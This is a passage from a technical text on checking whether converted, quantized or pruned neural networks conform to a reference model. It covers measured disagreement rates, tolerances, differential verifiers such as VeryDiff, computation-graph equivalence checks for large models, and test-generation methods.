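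In *DeltaNN*, Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023) tested whole models, using three image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) from four software frameworks. They converted each model from every framework to every other, varied the compiler's optimization level, and ran the models on four GPUs, from a mobile chip to a server card. For each of 5,500 images, they compared the top class before and after the change.

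| Outcome of the 36 conversions | Number |
|---|---|
| The conversion failed | 11 |
| The converted model gave some different labels | 15 |
| All labels matched | 10 |

Of the 15 conversions that changed any labels, 11 changed more than 35 percent of the labels. The worst, ResNet101 from TensorFlow Lite to Keras, changed every label. Changing the GPU or the optimization level changed no labels, even at a level that lets the compiler break the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic.

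Rounding during execution is unlikely to have caused differences this large. Louloudakis and colleagues traced one of the milder cases, in which 4 percent of labels changed, to weights that the converter had altered. Restoring the original weights removed every difference. The 2023 results cover older tools and only three models.

Language models are more sensitive because each token becomes part of the next input, so one changed token can alter the rest of a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, running in bfloat16 and always choosing the most likely token. Changing the number or type of GPUs or the batch size changed its accuracy by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. The paper proposes storing the weights in 16 bits and doing all calculations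 in 32 bits, which makes these differences in output much rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

### Exact match or tolerance

Requiring bit-identical outputs makes testing simple. Nobody has to choose or defend a tolerance, and any difference means something has changed. Rounding error cannot mask a small bug, such as the skipped product that passes TOSA's limit in bfloat16. Two parties can also compare short hashes of their outputs instead of the outputs themselves.

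Exact agreement is easy to achieve for integer networks because integer addition gives the same total in any order, provided that no intermediate result is clipped at the limit of the format. TOSA's requirement for exact integer results is therefore realistic across chips from different makers.

In floating point, an exact match requires every implementation to add numbers in the same order and round at the same points. A server therefore needs kernels (the small programs that run each operator) whose results do not depend on the batch size. Such a kernel must split a sum in the same way for one request as for 100, even when another split would be faster. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, built such kernels in 2025. In its test on a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 requests took about 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and about 42 seconds with the new ones, which the engineers had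 not finished optimizing.

Matching results across different chips is harder still. Cooper and colleagues' bit-identical linear layers ran only on Nvidia processors. A test that requires an exact match also rejects a candidate with smaller rounding errors than the reference, which is one argument for the approximate replication that Valot and colleagues recommend.

Requiring an exact match makes most sense when one organisation controls both set-ups, for example when it checks that an update to its own server has not changed the model's outputs. Developers sometimes switch to slower deterministic kernels only for testing. This helps them find faults, but users receive results from different kernels, so the developers still need a tolerance to compare the two.

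A tester who accepts a tolerance can base it on a worst-case error bound or on measured errors. With a valid worst-case bound, a correct implementation never fails, but more bugs can go undetected, and such a bound may not exist for a sum accumulated in bfloat16. A limit based on measurements is tighter, but like the noise floor, it depends on what the tester measured, so a correct new chip that adds in an unusual order may fail.

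Measured limits also need a rule for rare large errors. Suppose a tester sets the limit at the 99.9th percentile of the errors on trusted devices. A correct candidate with the same error distribution has about a 63 percent chance of exceeding it at least once in 1,000 independent outputs. The tester can allow a few outputs to exceed the limit, or combine a loose limit on each output with a strict one on the average size of the errors, as TOSA does.

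## Proving conformance for every input in a region

A proof of conformance covers every input in the region, including those that no test would reach. Programs called verifiers take a network, an input region and a condition on the output, and try either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region or to find an input for which it does not.

Most verifiers accept only one network, while a conformance claim involves two. The simplest solution is to merge the reference and the candidate.

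### Merging two networks into one

A product network copies its input to both models, runs them side by side and subtracts their outputs. ε-equivalence in the L∞ norm then becomes a question about a single network: can any of its outputs reach ε or −ε? ReLU layers can also compute the absolute difference, because for any two numbers a and b

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The two terms are 2 and 0 when a = 5 and b = 3, and 0 and 2 when a = 3 and b = 5. Their sum is 2 in both cases, so the merged network needs only operations that a verifier for ReLU networks can already handle.

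Proving top-1 equivalence takes more queries. For each ordered pair of classes k and j, the verifier searches for an input on which the reference ranks k highest but the candidate scores j above k. Ten classes require 90 queries.

Merging two equally wide layers produces a weight matrix four times the size of either layer's, and half its entries are zeros. If the candidate has fewer layers than the reference, it also needs extra layers that pass values on unchanged. Teuber and colleagues decided against merging in 2021 partly because this padding gives up the time a smaller candidate would otherwise save.

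### Why no method is always fast

In the same work, Teuber and colleagues proved that finding a violation of ε-equivalence between two ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Here the solution is a counterexample, which a tester can check by running both networks once. Proving equivalence means showing that no counterexample exists, which is coNP-complete. Nobody knows a general form of evidence that is as short and easy to check as a counterexample.

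The argument builds on an earlier result by other researchers that it is hard to decide whether a given network can produce an output that meets certain constraints. Teuber and colleagues use the network and the constraints to construct a second network that differs from the first by ε or more exactly when some input meets the constraints. A fast equivalence checker could therefore be used to solve the older problem quickly too. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved that top-1 equivalence is also coNP-complete, and that δ-top-1 equivalence is at least as hard.

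The difficulty comes from the ReLU neurons, each of which either passes its input on or returns zero. If you fix which neurons do which, both networks become linear, and a linear program (an optimization problem that computers solve quickly) gives the largest difference between them. But two networks with 100 neurons each have 2^200 combinations of neuron states, or about 10^60. Most of these never occur, and verifiers are designed to avoid listing them.

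These results describe the worst case, and many real pairs of networks are much easier to check. In practice, testers set a time limit, and some claims remain undecided when it expires, more often for larger networks and regions.

### Why separate bounds are too loose

Many verifiers avoid the combinations by computing cautious bounds on the values in each layer. This works badly if the verifier bounds each network separately and then subtracts. A small network from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, shows why. It takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

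ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which always lies between 0 and 2. Suppose the reference and the candidate are identical copies of it. A verifier that knows only their output ranges must allow for one copy returning 2 while the other returns 0. The difference then seems to lie anywhere from −2 to 2, although it is always zero.

The ranges don't record that both copies receive the same input. Zonotopes keep part of this information by representing each value as a constant plus multiples of shared terms, each of which can vary between −1 and 1. Here x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂.

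Multiplying by weights and adding keeps this form exact. So does ReLU(x₁ + x₂), because x₁ + x₂ is never negative. But x₁ − x₂ can have either sign, which makes the neuron "unstable", and no exact expression of this form exists for its output. The verifier uses 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, where the new term e₃ covers the error. (Athavale and colleagues use an error term twice as large, which is valid but wider than necessary.)

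Subtracting one copy from the other cancels e₁ and e₂. The error terms remain, because each copy has its own, so the difference now seems to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is better, but a larger network has many unstable neurons, and each adds an error term that doesn't cancel.

### Bounding the difference directly

Differential verification also bounds the difference between the two networks. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input, and the verifier updates the bound at every layer.

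Suppose a reference neuron computes ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂), the candidate rounds the weights to give ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), and both inputs lie between −2 and 2. The reference output ranges from 0 to 7.6 and the candidate output from 0 to 8, so these ranges alone show only that the reference minus the candidate is between −8 and 7.6. But before the ReLU, that difference is −0.1(x₁ − x₂), which lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.4.

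VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues published in 2024, extends this idea to whole networks using zonotopes. Let x be the values entering a layer of the reference, y the corresponding values in the candidate, and Δ = x − y. For the linear part of the layer, simple algebra gives

(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The term W₁Δ carries the existing difference forward. The other two terms are the difference this layer adds, and they are zero if its weights and constants have not changed.

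The ReLU step depends on whether each neuron is always on, always off or unstable:

| Reference neuron | Candidate neuron | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Zero |
| On | On | Δ, unchanged |
| On | Off | The reference's value |
| Off | On | Minus the candidate's value |
| Unstable | Off | The reference's approximate output |
| Off | Unstable | Minus the candidate's approximate output |
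| Unstable | On | Δ plus a correction, with a new error term |
| On | Unstable | Δ plus a correction, with a new error term |
| Unstable | Unstable | A fraction of Δ, with a new error term |

For two unstable neurons whose difference Δ lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, VeryDiff uses

λΔ − λl − μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ is half the larger of −l and u, and e is the new error term.

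For the neuron and its rounded copy, l = −0.4 and u = 0.4. This gives 0.5Δ + 0.2e, which again lies between −0.4 and 0.4.

If an output layer then multiplies the result by 2.1 in the reference and by 2 in the candidate, the true difference lies between −0.04 and 0, because the two weight changes nearly cancel. Subtracting separate zonotopes gives a range of about −8 to 8. The differential method gives −0.44 to 0.84, which is much closer but still does not prove the claim for a tolerance of 0.5.

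When a check fails, VeryDiff splits the input region in half along one input and checks each half. Splitting both inputs at zero produces four squares:

- Where x₁ is positive and x₂ is negative, both neurons are on, and the difference lies between −0.04 and 0.
- Where x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive, both neurons are off, and the difference is 0.
- In each of the two squares where the inputs have the same sign, the neurons are still unstable, but the bounds halve to −0.22 and 0.42.

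All four squares are now within the tolerance, which completes the proof. With the separate zonotopes, the proof would need five rounds of halving both inputs instead of one.

With 784 pixels instead of two inputs, halving the range of every input once would produce 2^784 pieces. VeryDiff therefore estimates how strongly each input affects the output bounds, including its effect through unstable neurons, and splits the input with the largest estimated effect. The method does not guarantee a decision, however long it runs.

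### How the methods developed

MILPEquiv, which Kleine Büning and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The usual encoding for a neuron with input z between l and u and output y consists of four conditions:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

A ReLU neuron with input z and output y can be encoded as linear constraints with a binary variable a. The constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and to equal 0 when a is 0. An optimizer can then search for the largest difference between the two networks' outputs, even if the networks have completely different designs. The method can also find the largest region around an input on which a claim holds. But it worked only for small networks, such as a pair with 84 ReLU neurons in total that classify digits in 64-pixel images.

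ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, from the same year, introduced differential verification. They are fast when the candidate is a copy of the reference with slightly changed weights, but they work only on networks with the same layer structure and cannot prove that two classifiers choose the same class.

Geometric path enumeration, which Teuber and colleagues extended to pairs of networks in 2021, can compare networks with different architectures. It passes a set of inputs through the reference and splits the set in two at every unstable neuron, so that the network is linear on each piece. It then passes each piece through the candidate, splitting it further where necessary, and compares the outputs. The result is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

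Nearly identical networks are especially hard to check with this method. A neuron and its rounded copy cut the set in almost the same place, which leaves very thin slivers on which optimization software makes numerical errors. Teuber and colleagues therefore used an exact solver to confirm that a piece was empty before discarding it. Their first version took about 15 hours on nine test problems, so they added approximations to speed it up. The improved tool, NNEquiv, beat MILPEquiv on four of five sets of ε-equivalence problems, but they still recommended ReluDiff and NeuroDiff for networks with truncated weights.

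Two methods from 2026 compare one network's outputs on two different inputs, which is a robustness question. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a problem by whether the difference between two matching neurons is positive or negative. On 817 problems, this solved more cases in less time than splitting on the sign of a single neuron, though it can still leave a claim undecided. Athavale and colleagues adapted VeryDiff's zonotopes to the same question. Their tool handled layers of 500 neurons, while earlier tools for their version of the question could handle about 15 ReLU neurons.

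(L, ε)-conformance compares two networks and two inputs at once. VeryDiff's formula for the linear part of a layer still holds if Δ starts at the difference between the inputs instead of at zero. A tool that combined both comparisons could therefore tighten checks that now rely on product networks, such as those on the rocket controllers.

### What verifiers can prove today

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with four other tools on pruned networks, with a limit of two minutes per problem. The ACAS Xu candidates had lost 5 to 30 percent of their neurons, and the tolerance was 0.05. The MNIST candidate, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, had lost 5 percent, and the tolerance on its scores was 1. Its input regions were small, and either let every pixel change by 3 to 6 grey levels or let a few chosen pixels take any value.

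| Tool | Method | ACAS Xu: proved / refuted (of 306) | MNIST: proved / refuted (of 701) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | Differential | 150 / 153 | 352 / 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | Product network | 121 / 150 | 175 / 110 |
| Marabou | Product network | 110 / 109 | 10 / 24 |
| NNEquiv | Path enumeration | 37 / 142 | 0 / 103 |
| MILPEquiv | Mixed-integer | 16 / 3 | Not run in full |

VeryDiff decided all but three of the ACAS Xu problems. Half of the claims were false, so pruning often pushed these networks outside the tolerance, even though the comparison excluded problems where the middle of the region already violated it. On the ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, and 141 times faster than Marabou.

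On MNIST, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was a factor of 517. Teuber and colleagues warn that this may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings reserved 80 percent of its time for refining bounds. α,β-CROWN was also limited to a single processor thread. The number of problems solved is the fairer comparison. VeryDiff proved twice as many claims as α,β-CROWN but found fewer counterexamples, a shortfall that Teuber and colleagues attribute to α,β-CROWN's attack methods, which search for counterexamples directly.

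NeuroDiff's software checks only one of a network's outputs, so it was compared with VeryDiff separately. VeryDiff proved more of these single-output claims as well, 169 against NeuroDiff's 121 for ACAS Xu and 457 against 410 for MNIST. The MNIST set included the largest network in the comparison, which had three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons.

The advantage depends on how similar the weights are. In tests on small classifiers of rice grains, the differential bound made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster in the median case when the weights had changed little. The gain shrank as the weights differed more, and it was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two. Differential verification therefore suits pruned, rounded or lightly retrained copies, but a student network with a different design needs one of the other methods.

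### Why plain top-1 equivalence does not benefit

For ε-equivalence, the verifier can check the property directly against the bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. In the MNIST tests, the differential bound raised the number of ε-equivalence proofs from 23 to 352, but reduced the number of top-1 proofs on the same kind of problem from 895 to 885.

Suppose the reference ranks class k first, and a verifier has proved that k's lead over class j differs by at most 1.5 between the two models. Top-1 equivalence must also hold for inputs on which the reference's lead is zero. On those inputs, the candidate's lead could be as low as −1.5, so the bound doesn't establish that the candidate also ranks k first. Computing the bound also takes time that the verifier could have spent splitting the region.

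δ-top-1 equivalence leaves out the inputs with small leads. At δ = 0.9, k must lead every other class by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. The candidate's lead is then at least 2.2 − 1.5 = 0.7, so it also chooses k.

This condition on the lead is simple enough for a linear program, but with more than two classes it also includes some inputs where the reference's confidence is below δ. With five classes and δ = 0.9, a lead of ln 9 over each of the other four classes gives a confidence of only 9/13, or 0.69. The proof therefore covers more inputs than it needs to, and the verifier can report a violation on an input that the claim does not cover. Such reports are easy to check by calculating the reference's confidence on that input.

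Teuber and colleagues tested δ-top-1 equivalence on small networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. For one network with two layers of 20 neurons, pruned by 10 percent and retrained, VeryDiff proved equivalence for δ = 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without the differential bound, it had covered only 19 percent of the input region after ten minutes.

Across all 1,600 problems, VeryDiff proved 77 claims and found counterexamples to 1,427, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. Many of the pruned networks were poor candidates for proof. Some clearly no longer matched the original, with accuracy down from about 75 percent to below 40 percent. As δ approaches 1, the differential bound helps less, but the claim also covers fewer inputs.

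### Quantized candidates

Quantization changes almost every weight by a small amount, so the term (W₁ − W₂)y in VeryDiff's formula shows how the number of bits affects a proof. If weights lie between −1 and 1, 4-bit quantization moves each one by at most 0.067 and 8-bit quantization by at most 0.004. In a layer that adds up 100 values of at most 1, the result can change by up to 6.7 with 4 bits and 0.39 with 8 bits.

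A developer usually wants the fewest bits that still preserve the network's decisions. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, search for them in a loop:

1. A genetic algorithm, which improves trial solutions by mutating and recombining them, chooses a number of bits for each layer. It minimises the total while keeping the original class on every counterexample found so far.
2. A model checker, which analyses program code mathematically, looks for an input near a known one on which the original and quantized networks choose different classes.
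3. If it finds one, the input joins the list of counterexamples and the loop starts again. If it finds none, the developer has a quantized network with a proof of top-1 equivalence on the regions checked.

Each failed proof therefore improves the next candidate. Matos and colleagues applied the loop to ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU neurons and to much smaller classifiers of digits, flowers and seeds. Their quantized networks ranged from about as accurate as those from an established quantization method to 72 percent more accurate.

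Their formula for a quantized layer rounds the weights and constants but not the values passing between layers, so it omits differences that would arise on a chip that also calculates in 8-bit integers. The loop uses two versions of each network, one in Python for choosing the bits and one in C for the proof. Matos and colleagues treat them as equivalent because they share the same parameters, which ignores rounding.

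QEBVerif is a verifier built for quantized networks, and it does not apply directly to pruned or retrained ones. Teuber and colleagues describe its analysis as sound and complete, meaning its proofs are valid and it can prove or disprove any claim of the kind it handles, given enough time.

### Large models: proving that two programs compute the same formula

The largest network in the VeryDiff comparison had 3,072 hidden neurons, while language models have billions of weights. Numerical proofs over a useful input region are far from feasible for them. But when two programs run the same weights, a tester can instead check whether both compute the same mathematical formula, which is easier.

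*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which often serves as a reference, with versions in vLLM, a program for serving models quickly. Their tool, EMERGE, records each program as a computation graph, whose nodes are operators and whose edges show where each operator's inputs come from. It then looks for nodes that compute the same thing.

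1. EMERGE matches the inputs and stored weights by comparing their values. One program may store a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the tool also tries simple rearrangements.
2. If both programs apply the same operator to matching inputs, the results match too.
3. Where the operators differ, EMERGE runs both programs and looks for nodes whose values agree within a tolerance of 0.01.
4. For each such pair, it proposes a rewrite rule, a general statement that two expressions are equal. In GPT-2, for instance, one program uses an operator called addmm and the other uses linear, with the weights transposed.
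5. It checks the rule, marks the two nodes as equal and repeats the process further along the graph.

If EMERGE marks the final outputs as equal, it reports that the programs are equivalent. Otherwise it reports the earliest mismatch it cannot explain.

For rules about simple arithmetic or operations that only rearrange numbers, EMERGE uses a solver to prove that both sides are always equal. One such rule equates two ways of cutting an array into pieces. They are equal only if the array is exactly 3 × 512 numbers wide, so EMERGE records this condition with the rule. For rules about more complex operators, such as softmax or a specialised attention routine, EMERGE tests both sides on random inputs. The addmm rule is one of these, so even the verdict on GPT-2 depends partly on random tests.

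EMERGE confirmed equivalence for correct versions of models from five families. Times ranged from 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion. EMERGE also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and traced six of them to the exact operator. An earlier tool that compares intermediate values detected seven of the 13. Two of the bugs EMERGE missed were in code branches that the test inputs did not reach, and the third involved weight loading, which the graphs do not include.

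Zhan and colleagues also found eight previously unknown problems, all of which developers confirmed. Under some settings, for example, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 option that controls how attention scores are scaled. vLLM also left out an adjustment for long texts in the first generation of Qwen models. That error occurs under default settings, but only when the text exceeds a certain length, so a short test prompt would miss it.

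EMERGE can report two programs as equivalent without bounding how far their outputs may differ. Its solver treats numbers as exact real numbers, so the order of additions makes no difference. Whenever it marks two nodes as equal, it also recalculates the later values from a shared result. This stops small differences from building up and hiding a bug, but EMERGE therefore never measures how much rounding error accumulates across the whole model. A tester who has shown that two programs share a formula still has to compare their outputs within a numerical tolerance.

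### From real numbers to the deployed program

Proofs about smaller networks have a similar problem. VeryDiff's proofs concern functions of real numbers, but the reference and candidate both run in floating point. Teuber and colleagues write that there is no principled argument that the results of any available equivalence verifier hold in floating point.

Rounding occurs both in the verifier's calculations and in the network's. The verifier's bounds may be slightly wrong because of its own rounding, but it can correct for this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Teuber and colleagues point out that this correction doesn't account for rounding when the network itself runs.

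An artificial example shows how far a candidate's floating-point output can differ from what a proof over the real numbers implies. The reference returns its input x, which lies between 0 and 1. The candidate adds 16,777,216 to x in one layer and subtracts it in the next. Over the real numbers the two are identical, and a verifier can correctly prove it. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the addition rounds x away and the candidate returns 0 for every input, an error of up to 1. The error disappears if a compiler combines the two constants before the program runs, so the result depends on a detail that the proof doesn't cover. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted to mislead a verifier could insert them.

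A tester can extend an ε-equivalence proof from real-number functions to the programs that compute them by adding a rounding allowance. Suppose a proof limits the difference between the real-number functions to 0.04, and an error analysis shows that each program stays within 0.001 of its own function throughout the region. The programs then differ by at most 0.042, which meets a tolerance of 0.05. A top-1 proof leaves no room for this allowance because it permits ties, and the smallest rounding error can break a tie the wrong way. The proof has to show instead that the top score leads every other score by a minimum margin.

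Counterexamples have the same weakness when they only just violate a claim. Rerunning one on another machine may give a slightly different output that no longer violates it. The 2025 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, allowed a margin of 0.000001 for counterexamples that do not replay on other hardware. This margin is far smaller than the ACAS Xu tolerance of 0.05. A wrong proof is harder to catch than a wrong counterexample because there is no single input to rerun.

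For integer arithmetic, a proof can cover the deployed circuit itself. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a PyTorch program with the logic gates of a chip design. Both multiply two pairs of 8-bit integers and add the results. A solver proved that their outputs always match exactly when the outputs are 8 bits wide, but it found a counterexample with 32-bit outputs. Zhu and colleagues traced the mismatch to the way the circuit widens its intermediate results. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, 100 × 2 wraps around to −56, while a wider calculation gives 200, and the two results share only their last eight bits. The proof needs no allowance for rounding error, but the circuit performs only two multiplications and an addition.

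## Searching for disagreements by testing

Testing works for networks far too large for a proof, and it checks the program that people will use, including its rounding errors. But passing a finite number of tests proves nothing about the other inputs unless the tester can rule out some kinds of fault in advance.

### Sound and exhaustive test suites

The theory comes from conventional software. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jan Tretmans developed a definition of conformance called ioco (input-output conformance) for systems that exchange messages, such as communication protocols. A system conforms if, after any exchange that the specification describes, it gives only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence counts as an output. If the specification requires a drinks machine to give either tea or coffee after a coin is inserted, a machine that always gives tea conforms,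 but one that gives soup or nothing does not.

A test suite is sound if every conforming system passes it, and exhaustive if every non-conforming system fails it. Soundness is easier to achieve, since even an empty suite is sound because no system fails it. In neural network testing, a conforming candidate can fail if the tester sets a tighter tolerance than the claim does or accidentally gives the candidate and the reference different inputs, and the suite is then unsound.

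An exhaustive test suite generally needs infinitely many tests. If a drinks machine works correctly for 1,000 coins and then breaks, any suite that stops at 1,000 coins misses the fault. For machines with a finite number of internal states, testers can build finite suites that are both sound and exhaustive, but they have to assume a limit on the number of states. A low enough limit rules out a machine that counts 1,000 coins before breaking.

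A neural network can hide a fault between test points in much the same way. Suppose the reference takes one input between 0 and 1, and the tester checks the candidate at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The candidate computes the reference's output plus

100 ReLU(x − 0.50) − 200 ReLU(x − 0.51) + 100 ReLU(x − 0.52).

These three extra neurons add a spike that rises to 1 at x = 0.51 and is zero outside 0.50 to 0.52. The candidate matches the reference exactly in all 11 tests. More tests would find this spike but could miss a narrower one. Black-box testing, which uses only a model's outputs, may therefore miss a difference that someone has planted.

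### Finite checks that cover every input

Rounding the inputs can make the number of possible inputs finite. Jia and Rinard rounded ACAS Xu sensor readings to a grid, which left each network with 860,672 possible inputs. Running all of them took 0.38 seconds for the smaller network and 0.87 seconds for the larger one. ReluVal, an established verifier, took 171 seconds to check property φ9 alone on the larger network. Testing every input also works for any kind of network, and if the tests run on the target implementation, the results include its rounding errors.

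The tester must include every grid point to which an input in the region can round, even if the point lies outside the region. Jia and Rinard checked φ9 on the 60 grid points inside its region. The grid's angles are about 0.157 apart, so an intruder angle of −0.4, at the edge of the region, rounds to −0.471. Including that angle raises the number of points from 60 to 90. A run over the whole grid already covers the extra points.

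Enumeration suits only networks with few inputs. Even ten inputs with 32 values each have about 10^15 combinations.

A tester can also cover a continuous region with a finite grid if both networks have known Lipschitz constants. The difference between their outputs then has a Lipschitz constant no larger than the sum of those two constants. One example is a region in which every input value lies between 0 and 1, with input distance measured in L∞.

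1. Suppose the constants add up to 10, the largest difference at any grid point is 0.05, and the claim allows at most 0.1.
2. The difference would have to grow by more than 0.05 between grid points to break the claim.
3. It can grow by at most 10 times the distance from the nearest grid point, so it cannot do so within a distance of 0.05/10 = 0.005.
4. If the tester divides each input's range into intervals of 0.01 and tests the midpoints, every input is within 0.005 of a tested point. This takes 100 points per dimension.

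Two inputs need 10^4 tests and five need 10^10. At a million tests a second, two inputs take a hundredth of a second, five take almost three hours, and eight would take more than 300 years.

Results close to the tolerance need a finer grid. If the largest observed difference were 0.09, the same argument would require 500 points per dimension. The constants must also come from a proof, and proven constants are often much larger than the true ones. If the tester could only prove that their sum is at most 250, networks with five inputs would need about 10^17 tests. The spike has a slope of 100, so the constants of two networks that differ by it must add up to at least 100, and the assumption in step 1 rules out the spike.

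### Replaying recorded inputs

For larger networks, testers have to search for counterexamples without covering the whole region. The simplest way is to run both models on recorded inputs and list the disagreements. Testers should first measure the noise floor by comparing the reference with itself.

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) followed this procedure with four image classifiers and a model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Rane prepared each input once so every program received identical numbers. Rerunning the original models, or varying the batch size or the number of processor threads, changed no decisions on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences.

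Rane then converted the models with four common tools for running networks on phones and servers. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every decision. TensorRT's default setting, which allows a less precise format, changed nine of one image model's decisions.

Conversion to 8-bit integers had much larger effects. On two networks designed for mobile devices, accuracy fell by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points. An ordinary accuracy check would catch that. But four other image conversions kept their accuracy within one point of the original's and still changed more than 2 percent of decisions:

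| Model and converter | Change in accuracy (points) | Decisions changed | Disagreement between two builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50, ONNX Runtime | −0.15 | 4.07% | 3.44% |
| ResNet 50, ExecuTorch | −0.48 | 2.48% | 1.73% |
| ResNet 50, LiteRT | −0.42 | 2.42% | 1.60% |
| DeiT tiny, LiteRT | −0.06 | 3.65% | 4.16% |

In the first row, the conversion corrected 102 of the original model's mistakes and introduced 114 new ones. It also replaced about 100 wrong answers with different wrong answers.

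The last column compares two builds made with the same converter and settings. They differ only in the 256 sample inputs that the converter used to choose the range of each set of integers. A test result therefore applies only to the build tested, so developers need to repeat the test when they rebuild the model with new samples.

### Testing near decision boundaries

Testers can find more disagreements by choosing inputs for which the reference model's two highest probabilities are close. Rane ranked 2,000 training inputs by the gap between these probabilities in the original model and kept the 200 with the smallest gaps. LiteRT's 8-bit version of ResNet 50 disagreed with the original on 51 of these inputs, compared with 10 of 200 randomly chosen ones.

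This set of 200 images revealed at least one changed decision in each of the 40 image conversions that had changed at least 0.5 percent of decisions in the full test. Random images revealed a change in 95 percent of those conversions, but with so few conversions, the difference could be due to chance. Ranking the conversions by their results on the small set also gave nearly the same order as the full test, so the set could serve as a quick first check after each build.

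A tester should supplement such inputs with randomly chosen ones to catch gross faults. Before the main runs, Rane predicted that small gaps would identify the changed decisions for every 8-bit conversion. The prediction held for ResNet 50 and DeiT but failed for the two mobile networks, where conversion did so much damage that confident decisions changed too. The 51 changes in 200 are not an estimate of the disagreement rate in ordinary use, because the tester chose inputs whose decisions were likely to change.

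### Generating new inputs

*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) points out that a compressed model with nearly unchanged accuracy usually disagrees with its original on few of the training and test images. Developers may then wrongly conclude that the two models behave almost identically. To look for more disagreements, they have to generate new inputs.

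If the tester can calculate gradients, they can use them to change an input so that the outputs move further apart. In the earlier example, the neuron is ReLU(1.9x₁ − 1.9x₂), its rounded copy is ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), both inputs lie between −2 and 2, and the tolerance is 0.3. At (0.5, 0) the outputs differ by 0.05, and the gradient shows that raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases the difference. Changing each input by 0.5 three times leads to (2, −1.5), where the difference of 0.35 exceeds the tolerance, so this input is a counterexample.

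A search that starts at (−1, 1) can't move, because both neurons return zero there and at nearby inputs, which makes the gradient zero. Testers therefore start from many inputs. Networks that round their intermediate values cause the same problem, because a rounded value stays constant over small changes and then jumps. Testers commonly calculate the gradient from a version without rounding and check each result on the real candidate.

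Mutation needs only the models' outputs:

1. Start with a recorded input, such as a photograph.
2. Make a small random change, for example by adding noise, blurring or rotating it.
3. Discard the result if it is no longer a realistic input.
4. Run both models. If they disagree beyond the tolerance, record a counterexample.
5. Otherwise, keep the changed input if it moved the outputs further apart, and repeat from step 2.

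This is slower than following a gradient but works on compiled programs and on models behind an interface.

A tester who has no recorded inputs can use random noise. In *Black Boxes, White Noise*, Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023) drew on a collection of 56,355 classifiers from GitHub. They fed random numbers to pairs of models and compared how each model ranked its outputs. In their experiments, this method distinguished similar models from dissimilar ones with 94 percent accuracy. However, their standard of similarity is loose, since two functions count as similar even if one always returns twice the other's value. Noise can reveal that a model is the wrong one, but agreement on noise is weak evidence that two models agree within a tight tolerance on realistic inputs.

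Concolic testing combines ordinary ("concrete") test runs with symbolic analysis of the network. Sun and colleagues' method runs the network on a known input, then selects a target that no test has met yet, such as switching on a particular neuron. If the on-off states of the neurons that feed into it stay fixed, that part of the network is linear, so a linear program can find the smallest change to the input that meets the target. The tool then runs the network on the new input and repeats the process.

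For the rounded neuron, such a program can start from (−1, 1), where the gradient search failed. If x₁ must exceed x₂ by at least 0.1, the nearest input in L∞ is (0.05, −0.05). The neuron is on at that input, and a gradient search can continue from there.

Sun and colleagues test robustness with a method that separates generating inputs from judging results. The search for new inputs needs only one network. A conformance tester could use the same generator but compare each output with the reference's.

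### Does neuron coverage help?

Developers of conventional software often measure the share of a program's statements that their tests run. This is little help with a neural network, which executes nearly the same statements for every input. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria based on neurons:

- Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test switches on.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts how many neurons the tests push above or below the range of values seen in training.
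- Criteria modelled on MC/DC, a testing rule from avionics, require pairs of tests in which a change in one neuron switches another neuron in the next layer.

High coverage does not guarantee conformance. One test of the rounded neuron at (1, 0) gives 100 percent neuron coverage. The outputs differ by 0.1 there, within the tolerance of 0.3, but by 0.4 at (2, −2).

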